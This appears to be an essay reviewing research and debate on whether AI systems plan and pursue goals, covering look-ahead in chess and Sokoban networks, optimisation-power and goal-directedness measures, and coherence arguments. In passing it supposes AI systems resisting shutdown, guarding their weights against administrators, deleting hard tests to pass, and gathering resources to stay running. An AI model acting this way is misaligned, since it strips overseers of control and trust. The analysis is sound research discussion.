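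This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues chose hard tactical puzzles, so we can't infer from the result how Leela handles ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also gave evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

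A network can also look ahead and then play a different move from the one it found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network seems to find the solution partway through its layers and then drop it. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, finding a planning mechanism in a network doesn't guarantee that the mechanism determines the output.

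Research on the game Sokoban gives a fuller picture of a plan being built. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse, and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small recurrent network, which repeatedly updates the same memory, to play the game. They did not give it a search procedure or a model of the game.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that this network sometimes walks in circles before difficult stretches, which gives it more time to compute. They trained probes to predict its later moves, and when they used the probes to edit its memory, its moves changed to match. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found that the network's memory recorded, square by square, the directions in which it would later walk or push a box. Editing these records changed its route. They also found that the plans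 emerged during training at around the same time as the ability to benefit from extra time to compute.

In a 2025 follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. This is much closer to the structural account than storing a rhyme is, because the network builds candidate routes, discards ones that fail, and acts on what remains. But the network is small, with about a million parameters, and every plan in its game fits on a small grid.

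### Chess without a search program

A chess program can also play very well without a search program. In *Grandmaster-level chess without search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates, using data from 10 million games. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess.

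The network predicts how good each legal move is, and a simple program then plays the move with the highest prediction. This is still a search, though only one move deep, so the system's strength doesn't show that strong chess can do without consequentialism. The system has no program that works through the replies to each move, and the replies to those.

Stockfish had already done that work for the training positions. Likewise, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the search results of an earlier Leela. In both cases a search took place before the network played, much as someone might use Machine A to fill in Machine B's table.

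But a table would be useless in a position it didn't contain, and most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. The network must have compressed what it learned into something that works on new positions. It may have learned a very large number of patterns, such as which pieces are vulnerable to a fork, or it may have learned to look ahead internally, and we can't tell which from its rating. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss's network is similar to Leela in architecture and strength, so their findings make internal look-ahead a real possibility there too.

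The network plays without the search program. The teacher's search happened beforehand, and the weights retain some of its results. It remains unclear whether the weights contain a procedure for searching or only what was learned from past searches.

Compression also loses a search program's ability to spend longer on hard positions, because a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation in every position. This can make a large difference to playing strength. In 2017, DeepMind rated its Go program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search, but at 3,055 when the network played alone, choosing whichever move it rated highest. The lower rating was slightly below that of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

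Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game on average. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The formula isn't reliable at such extremes, but the difference is clearly enormous. And the network was only as good as it was because it had trained on the results of its own searches.

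On the structural account, the answer therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. We can tell that AlphaGo Zero with its search program qualifies without looking inside the network. The network alone may or may not qualify, and we can find out only through experiments like those on Leela.

### Looking for a goal

A system could plan without our knowing what it plans for, so some researchers have tried to detect goals as well. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from how a policy might have come about. If a system gets reward in only a few states, doing well requires it to consider consequences far in the future. They therefore call a policy π more goal-directed the larger this ratio is:

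G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | dense reward)

If the two kinds of reward were equally common to begin with, a classifier can estimate the ratio. When it gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from sparse reward, G is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

They tried something similar with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it further on mathematics problems, counting the error on only one random token per text for some copies and on every token for others. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their activations. On models trained with a different set of problems, the classifier rated the one-token models most likely to be sparse, the ten-token models next, and the all-token models least likely. Xu and Rivera describe the evidence as preliminary.

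The classifier may have detected a side effect of this kind of training. A model that learns from one token per text gets much less feedback, and noisier feedback, than one that learns from every token, and this could affect the activations whatever the model is aiming at. Sparse reward makes a player look ahead because its early moves affect whether it reaches the reward, but a model that predicts one random token from the preceding text has no such reason to look ahead. A better test would train models towards different outcomes with the same amount of feedback and check whether the classifier could tell them apart.

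*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises two further objections. The same goal can take very different forms in different systems, so a probe trained on some systems may miss it in others. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. Their example is a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would reveal only the search for something yellow, and we would also need to know what is yellow in its surroundings to conclude that it will find cheese.

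They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion seems premature, since both tasks involved sorting points into groups and gave the networks no goal to pursue. Xu and Rivera used activations, which may be much easier to read than raw weights. The experiment does show that training on different objectives doesn't always leave a difference that a simple probe can find.

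### Planning over longer stretches

Worries about consequentialism in AI concern outcomes much further away than a rhyme or a checkmate. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested lookahead over a longer range by having four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

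Probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based only on how common each type was. They also reliably beat predictions made from the text so far, but only for the next event. Anyone reading a story about a feud can tell that it will probably contain more quarrels. The probes may therefore predict later events from the kind of story it is, even if the network has no plan for how it will go.

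Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models towards or away from events that change relationships. In one model, steering raised the share of such events by up to 26 percentage points or lowered it by up to 33, although the strongest setting sometimes produced repetitive text. The other model had an equally readable signal but didn't respond to steering as intended.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that models don't have a longer plan in mind when they reason in writing before they answer. Probes sometimes found a rough signal of the final answer early in the reasoning, especially for questions that depend more on understanding meaning than on working through steps. Precise information about the answer tended to appear only near the end. Answers read from the early signal were also less accurate than the answers the model gave without writing out any reasoning, which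 is hard to explain if the model had already worked out the solution.

A plan that the system rejected is even harder to find. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to use a probe on a language model's activations to identify the path the model had not chosen in small invented worlds with fixed rules. The probe was right on both members of a matched pair 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simple predictor that used only the text and the model's choice.

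Later tests showed that such a probe can mislead. If there are only a few options, knowing which one the model chose may be enough to infer the rest by elimination. Sion designed pairs of worlds in which the model's choice stayed the same and only the unchosen path changed. In the strictest condition the probe scored 52.1%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Reading a future option from the activations is therefore not enough to establish that a model weighed it against alternatives. Nor does the probe's failure show that the model considered only one path, because another probe might have found the others.

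None of these experiments tested a frontier model on a task lasting hours. On such a task, a model may write its plan down, follow it for thousands of steps, and revise it when a tool fails or a test comes back negative. People can then read much of the plan in the model's notes and files, though these may leave out some of what influences it. Researchers can learn why a model wrote "rabbit" by patching one activation at a line break. To show that a model was working towards an outcome over a whole project, they would need to find where it represents that outcome, change it, and see the rest of the work change to match.

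## Consequentialism as a property of the path through time

On the behavioural account, a system is consequentialist if events end in the same narrow set of outcomes from many different starting points, however the system brings this about. Some AI safety researchers describe such a system as funnelling history. Machine C, the parcel planner that rewinds time, is consequentialist on this account because it delivers every day, even though nobody would find a destination inside it.

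### Whose possibilities?

Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, questioned in what sense a consequentialist narrows anything down, since events happen only one way. He raised this puzzle in the comments on the published conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The robot either reaches the door or doesn't, and the other endings exist only in somebody's model of what could have happened.

Kumar saw two possible answers. The possibilities might be ours, in which case we list what we think could have happened and notice that the system did very well compared with the list. Or they might be the system's own, in which case it represents several outcomes, which may not match our list, and chooses among them. He thought Yudkowsky mostly meant the system's own possibilities, but phrases like "funnel history" seemed to make more sense if the possibilities were ours. Both lists exist for Machine A,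 which simulates eight routes on a map, but only ours exists for Machine C.

Rob Bensinger answered by comparing consequentialists to literal funnels. Someone who finds water in a container with a small opening, and sees that none has spilled, may suspect that a funnel was there. Even if the universe could only have gone one way, water ends up like this much more often in places with funnels than in places without them. He added that some consequentialists are too weak to achieve much, just as some funnels are broken or never get used.

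Yudkowsky compared the puzzle to one about entropy. At any moment, the molecules of a gas are in one exact arrangement, yet physicists say the gas has high entropy. They can say this because they count all the arrangements that would look the same to them.

Kumar still wanted to know what corresponds to the water. He suggested calling something an *outcome pump* if it is effective at achieving outcomes, as judged by our models. He reserved "consequentialist" for a system that selects actions by its own forecasts, or whose behaviour results from such selection in its past. Any competent consequentialist is then an outcome pump, but the converse is less obvious, and Kumar mentioned fires and black holes as apparent counterexamples.

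Yudkowsky asked him to forget about consequentialists in this sense and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines", he wrote. Another comment suggested that physics may have developed in the opposite order, with people arriving at the concept of work by thinking about particular engines. Yudkowsky's order still has a practical advantage, because we can often observe what a system brings about long before we know how it works.

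### Why one path isn't enough

Nobody could tell the four parcel machines apart by watching a film of one morning when the bridge was open. The essay *Defining optimization* points out that, whatever path a system takes, someone could claim it was optimising for that path's exact ending. For example, if Machine D's fixed route takes the robot to a closed bridge, someone could say that D was aiming for the closed bridge.

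The property therefore has to belong to a set of paths rather than a single one. The set contains the path that occurred and the paths that would have occurred under other conditions. The system's policy and the range of conditions we choose to consider determine which paths are in the set.

That range can change the verdict. On the three kinds of day described earlier, Machines A and C always arrive, Machine B arrives on two, and Machine D arrives on one. If the roadworks never happened, B would look as good as A. If there were eight kinds of day, each with a different working route, D would arrive on one in eight, which is no better than turning at random.

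Counterfactuals can also reveal an ability that the actual events did not show. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give the example of the best poker player at a table, who loses because of bad cards but would probably have won with different ones. They take this as a reason not to judge agency by behaviour alone. The example does show that one evening's behaviour is too little to judge by, but a record of a thousand deals would show who plays best without anyone looking inside the players' heads.

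### Optimisation power

How narrow does the set of outcomes have to be? Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). First, rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Then count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, divide by the total number, and convert the result to bits:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

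If the parcel robot's eight routes end at eight different places, reaching the door is worth 3 bits. Ending at the second-best place would be worth 2 bits, since two outcomes in eight are at least that good. In a city with a hundred junctions and only one working sequence of turns, a successful delivery is worth 100 bits.

The formula needs a preference ordering, and one is easy to invent afterwards. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. We could say that a mind wanted exactly that string, which would give it 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to a system only if stating the goal and the system's power lets us describe what happens more briefly than we otherwise could. The random string fails this test because naming it as the goal takes as long as reporting it.

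There must also be no equally good description that leaves goals out. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that it *wants* to land heads. Yudkowsky thought that talk of optimisation helps most when we can disturb a system enough that we lose track of its steps but can still predict its narrow final outcome. The far stronger chess player is an example, since the win is easier to predict than any single move.

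The formula also needs a default, meaning how likely each outcome would have been without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses default probabilities instead of counting outcomes equally. Arriving counts as 3 bits if the robot would otherwise turn at random, but only 0.15 bits if it would otherwise follow signposts that lead to the door nine times out of ten.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, several readers were uneasy about this. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person doing the same thing can have very different scores. One reader also worried that a programmer who knows what an algorithm will output would not be surprised by it, which seems to imply that the algorithm isn't optimising. Another replied that the surprise is relative to the belief that no optimiser is present, so knowing about the algorithm doesn't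 reduce its score. This answers the worry about the programmer but not the one about the taco, because someone still has to decide what would have happened without the system. That is easy enough for a robot at three junctions, but for a large company's effect on a country it would be mostly guesswork.

Rankings also ignore how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's utility above the worst one. But adding a terrible enough outcome pushes the scores towards zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

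### Recovering from a push

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at whether a system recovers from disturbances rather than at how improbable its final state is. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and improves it by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still finishes at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable partway through. A team of builders has the same robustness. If someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders put them back up in the morning. A satellite lacks this robustness,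 because a push leaves it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

Flint considers the whole physical system, which here includes the planner, the robot and the streets. Machine A prints three turns at the depot, and the robot follows them blindly. If the bridge closes overnight, Machine A prints a different route and the parcel arrives. But if a passer-by carries the robot to another street after the first junction, the remaining turns lead somewhere else. The system recovers from disturbances before departure but not after it. A version that planned again at every junction could handle both. Demski's distinction between selection and control applies here too, because choosing a good plan doesn't guarantee that anything will correct the robot's course once it has set off.

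A reader of the essay raised the case of a program that finds the lowest point of a suitable function by solving an equation, without making a series of guesses that we could disturb along the way. The program seems to be optimising, but Flint's definition requires something that moves towards a target over time. We could still test the program by giving it many different functions and checking whether it always returns the lowest point. This test treats the choice of function as the starting point.

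Systems also differ in how easily we can change their target. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it equally robust. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory cells would make it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not retargetable. We can redirect Machine A just by giving it a new address, but to redirect Machine B we would have to rewrite every row of its table.

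Shah argued that this could matter for safety because developers want AI systems that can do more tasks and withstand more kinds of disturbance, and one possible disturbance is people trying to switch the system off. On a purely behavioural account, a closed bridge and a pressed off switch may both be obstacles to a system reaching its target.

### A ball, a fire, a bottle cap and a thermostat

If the behavioural account is based only on where things end up, it may count far too many systems as consequentialist. The table compares some simple systems with a robot whose job is to get a ball to the bottom of a bowl.

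| System | Reaches the same end from many starts | Recovers from a push | Gets round a new obstacle | A small change gives it a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Forest fire | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot moving a ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *bottle cap* is the easiest to exclude. It keeps water in a bottle, but if a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. As Flint points out, the water also starts and ends in the same set of arrangements, so the range of possible arrangements doesn't narrow over time.

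The ball satisfies Flint's definition, though weakly. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl, and does so again if someone nudges it. But it stops at the first barrier that gravity can't get it past, whereas a capable robot would lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which increases with the range of disturbances a system can overcome. Measurements of the ball's optimisation power are less stable because they depend on the default chosen for comparison. Reaching the bottom counts as about 10 bits if the ball could by default lie in any of 1,000 equally large places, but almost none if the default already includes gravity.

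A *forest fire* is a harder case. A spark almost anywhere in a dry forest can lead to the same burnt ground, and if firefighters put out one corner, the flames next to it may set it alight again. A fire will even go round a pond. But it spreads wherever there is fuel and never burns less now in order to burn more later, whereas an arsonist might carry a torch across a mile of bare ground to reach another forest.

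Whether a burnt forest is a narrow outcome also depends on how we describe it. If we record only whether each of 100 trees is standing, a forest with none standing is one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰. If we count arrangements of atoms, far more of them are smoke and ash than forest. Flint similarly argues that the universe as a whole is an extremely weak optimising system at best, because the disordered states it tends towards make up nearly all its possible configurations.

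The *thermostat* brings a room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, and if someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer. It is also very easy to retarget by turning the dial. But it can't do much else, and if someone unplugs the heater, it doesn't find another way to warm the room.

Kagan and colleagues note that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, although most people wouldn't. They propose that an agent must be able to change how it processes information as a result of its activity. A thermostat fails this condition because it always applies the same rule. The condition tests whether a system learns, which may be a reasonable requirement for agency but would be a poor one for consequentialism, because Machine A also runs the same program every day.

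A critic of Flint's essay thought its main fault was leaving out learning. The critic argued that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and that a definition that ignores this groups AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which also tend strongly towards certain outcomes but need very different remedies. The objection is fair if we want a definition of agency. For the behavioural account, it is a reason to care about how many kinds of situation a system can handle. A virus that spreads well in human lungs, for example, can respond to a new vaccine factory only by mutating.

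### Explaining behaviour by a goal

A very improbable outcome is evidence of an optimiser only if it is more likely with an optimiser than without one. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined that every optimiser we might meet would achieve at least 100 bits. In that case, an outcome worth only 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser, even though it has just a one-in-1,024 chance of arising without one, because an optimiser would have done much better.

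*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to make this comparison. It describes a system either as a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which optimises some function, and calculates the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. The paper demonstrates the method on the movements of an object in a small grid world.

The parcel machines show how this could work. Suppose that the eight routes lead to eight places, and that every place stays reachable on every kind of day. The agent explanation is that the machine always goes to one place, but we don't know which. The device explanation is that the machine has a table with an arbitrary route for each kind of day. We watch it reach the same door on k kinds of day. The agent explanation gave this a probability of 1/8, and the device explanation gave it (1/8)ᵏ, so the evidence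 favours the agent by

8ᵏ⁻¹ to 1.

After one kind of day, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many times we watch, which is the formal version of the point that a single path proves nothing. The ratio is 8 to 1 after two kinds of day and 64 to 1 after three. The method can be wrong, however. Machine B is a table, but it also gets 8 to 1 after an open bridge and a closed bridge, because whoever filled in the table chose routes that work. We can tell that it is a table only by watching what it does when there are roadworks.

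*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a different counterfactual. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would have learned or chosen to act differently if its actions had had different effects. Suppose a mechanic swaps two wires, so that the robot turns right whenever it is instructed to turn left. Machine A will output the opposite turns if its simulation includes the swap, and the parcel will still arrive. Machine D will still output left-left-right.

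Whether a trained network passes this test depends on when it has to adapt. A network with fixed parameters might not respond to the swap, but if developers had trained it on robots with swapped wires, it would have learned different outputs. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether gradient descent would count as an agent under this definition, since it adjusts parameters according to their effects.

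### Goal-directedness in bits

Kumar's paper gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

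In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. The calculation has these steps:

1. Choose the decision to explain (which way the mouse moves) and the outcome it might be aiming for (getting the cheese).
2. Give each outcome a utility U, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
3. For every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, find the most random policy that does exactly that well. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill.
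4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse really does.
5. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

For a single decision d in situation s, the policies in the third step have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum is over all the options d′. The number β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. With n options, the measure is then

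MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n)].

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts every move perfectly and a coin flip would have been right half the time. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy also assigns 80% to the cheese. Its average log score is 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2, or −0.72. The coin flip scores −1, so the mouse gets about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19.)

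A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could instead give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

The table applies both measures in bits to the parcel machines, on the assumption that the three kinds of day are equally common and a failed delivery is worth nothing. For MEG, each route counts as a single choice among eight, and the prediction can depend on the kind of day.

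| Planner | Average optimisation power | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Machine B | 2 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Machine C | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Machine D | 1 bit | 0.21 bits |
| Random turns | 0.38 bits | 0 bits |

If the bridge were open every day, all four machines would score 3 bits on both measures. Lucky arrivals add something to the random planner's score for optimisation power but nothing to its score for MEG. Neither measure distinguishes Machine A from Machine C, although one has a map and the other has a time machine.

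MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid world where an agent tries to reach a goal while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When they replaced more of the agent's best moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero. In another experiment, they made the goal larger, from one square up to four in each direction. The agent's score for the official goal fell, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best explained the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

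They also prove that if an agent can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. We might therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome. But we would have to record everything about tomorrow that matters for next week, and a system with a distant goal could be relying on a detail nobody thought to record.

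Choosing which variables to record is a problem for MEG in general. If we leave out the variable a system is optimizing, its score may be misleadingly low. If we include the system's own actions as possible goals, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, because we can describe its goal as doing exactly what it did. The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the world.

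### Is it about the system or the model?

These problems led Rajcic and Søgaard to argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

MacDermott and colleagues test the measure on strange versions of the mouse. In one there is no cheese, so every way of moving gets the same score of zero, and we can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. In another a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Whether it counts as collecting black holes depends on how we model its choices. MEG is supposed to measure evidence of goals, so these cases are less damaging than they look. They say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals, and we can get more evidence by putting some cheese in the grid.

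Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about how finely to describe a goal. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. We could test this by swapping the cheese for an olive, but then we would have to ask whether any olive would do. There is always a finer distinction that the tests so far haven't settled.

When a second mouse is added to the example, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it, and the methods that drop this assumption quickly require too much computation. This matters in practice because AI systems increasingly interact with people and with one another.

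The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict some things, such as planets, from their physical make-up. For others, such as animals, it usually works better to take what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as if it has beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do what serves them. According to Dennett, we are justified in ascribing a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. If he is right, a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour is also a measure of how goal-directed the system is. MacDermott and colleagues based MEG on this idea, and Orseau and colleagues had based their earlier method on it too.

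Rajcic and Søgaard answer that accepting Dennett's view means giving up on objective measurement, because several interpretations may predict a system's behavior equally well. Kagan and colleagues object similarly to theories that make agency depend on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then be a property of a perspective.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay may contain the sharpest version of this problem, although he didn't present it as an objection. He noted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance towards humans, because it could predict our brains the way we predict a machine's moving parts. If having goals just means that someone finds it useful to ascribe them, people would have no goals from that mind's point of view.

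The behavioural account doesn't have to go that far. Whether the parcel reaches the door on all three kinds of day doesn't depend on who is watching or how clever they are. The observer chooses which kinds of day to consider and which outcomes to count as the same. Once people agree on those, they can all run the test and get the same answer, just as people who agree on a scale can agree on the temperature. This also partly answers Kumar, because we choose the possibilities but don't decide whether the system narrows them.

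Two careful people could still choose different sets of situations and reach opposite verdicts about the same system. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a score means little without a statement of the situations and outcomes it is based on.

### Measuring language models

A language model's immediate outputs are text, and MEG is uninformative about whether the model pursues its own text. To apply the behavioural account to a model, we have to pick outcomes outside the text, such as whether a program works after the model edits it. Rajcic and Søgaard's example is a model that runs on a server and tries to stop anyone from getting administrator access to its weights.

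We also have to separate what a model is trying to do from what it can do. A model that fails to fix a program may lack the ability, or may not have put in the effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) test the relevant abilities separately. From the results, they estimate how well a model would do on a larger task if it made full use of those abilities, and compare this with how well it does.

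Suppose a model's separate skills should let it finish a task 90% of the time, while random actions would succeed 10% of the time. If the model finishes the task 70% of the time, we could say that it achieved (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 75%, of the improvement available to it. A weaker model whose skills should let it succeed 50% of the time, and which does so, would score 100%. By this measure, it would be more goal-directed despite succeeding less often.

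Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI that were current in April 2025, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Developers have since trained newer models much more heavily to complete long tasks, so the result may not hold for models in use in late 2026.

A shortfall isn't necessarily a fault either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require only partial goal-directedness, since the end doesn't justify every means. A model that could make a program pass its tests by deleting the difficult ones, but doesn't, leaves an ability unused. Restraint of this kind and laziness can produce the same score, so evaluators would have to look at which abilities the model left unused.

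Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching how AI agents' behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations, for example whether they persist when conditions change, rather than scoring their goals. This avoids deciding what a model's goal really is, but someone still has to choose the conditions. The simulation also has to resemble the ways people will use the system later, which keep changing. If the system might be dangerous, evaluators can't check the resemblance by letting it act freely in the real world.

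## Caring about end states and caring about whole histories

The behavioural account classifies a system by the paths the world takes when the system acts. A system can also care about the path itself. One parcel robot might care only that the parcel is at the door by noon, while another also cares whether it drove through anyone's garden on the way. When the roads are clear, an observer couldn't tell the two apart.

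### End states, histories and conduct

A preference over *future states* depends only on s_T, the state of the world at some later time T. The system scores a plan by the expected value of U(s_T), so two paths that end in the same state get the same score. A preference over *histories* can depend on everything that happens along the way. Its utility function has the form U(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where each a is an action the system takes. An example is a robot's preference for crossing as few gardens as possible during its working life.

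A preference about *conduct* concerns the action the system is considering now. In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, uses a prohibition on lying to show how this differs from a preference about whole histories. An agent that accepts the prohibition rejects any action that involves lying, even if honesty now will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted a history with as few of its own lies as possible would lie now to avoid the other five.

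We can still describe the honest agent with a utility function over histories, one that gives great weight to the agent not lying at time t. But as Carlsmith notes, the function then has to change over time, because a moment later the agent cares about not lying at *that* moment.

Caring about histories doesn't make a system safe. Suppose a machine tries to maximize paperclip-years, where one paperclip lasting one year counts as one. It has much the same reasons to collect steel and stay switched on as a machine that tries to maximize the number of paperclips at the end. Preferences over histories are not unusual, either. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over a whole history, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a theoretical paper in that field, starts from such preferences.

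### A utility function for twitching

Many people expect a very capable AI to behave as if it maximised expected utility, often because of *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that an agent that chooses in any other way will sometimes lose out by its own standards. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes retells Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. Byrnes points out that this wastes money only if the customer's concern is which pizza they end up with. They may instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, and be paying a few cents for that entertainment.

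Rohin Shah had made the general version of this point in 2018. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, an agent that follows the policy scores 100, and one that ever departs from it scores less. Every policy therefore maximises some utility function over histories.

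One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. In the discussion that followed, he and his readers imagined a random number generator wired to the robot's motors. Even if the robot breaks down, we can write a utility function that awards a point for breaking down at exactly that moment. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) disputes Shah's conclusion but restates his observation fairly. It more charitably describes the twitching robot as an agent with refined tastes that cares about whole histories.

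So we learn nothing about whether a system is dangerous just from the fact that it maximises a utility function. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to twitch *as much as possible* would be a threat, since it might gather resources to keep itself from breaking down. The robot with the random number generator also twitches, but it won't gather resources to protect itself.

Shah later added a thought experiment about a deterministic universe that the AI can predict perfectly. The best-known coherence result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, derives expected utility from a few rules for choosing between gambles. Most of those rules don't apply without uncertainty, which leaves roughly the requirement that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Shah thought it should seem very strange that anyone could infer from this requirement that an AI would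 kill everybody.

He wasn't arguing that AI is safe. He expected people to build goal-directed systems, and objected only to treating the theorem as the reason.

### Where simple goals would come from

Shah's function restates the complete policy, so for an arbitrary policy it would be as unwieldy as a complete route table. The worrying claim concerns much simpler preferences about the future, such as "more paperclips", which favour gathering resources in almost any situation. Shah expected a system that explicitly represented its utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

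*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Training is one candidate for that connection. A more recent critic argued that an agent could in theory enjoy trading in circles, but that reinforcement learning would weed out such an agent because training grades strategies by their later outcomes.

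Another commenter answered that this supplies a premise Shah had said was missing. To make the case for danger, someone first has to explain why the agent cares about outcomes. It then follows that a very competent agent will tend to seek resources and resist interference. Facts about training might provide that explanation, but coherence can't, because an agent can have perfectly coherent preferences about things other than outcomes. The commenter still strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought the lack of a proof left an important opening for safety research.

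That seems the right way to divide the argument. It also weakens any claim of mathematical certainty, because different developers reward different things in training.

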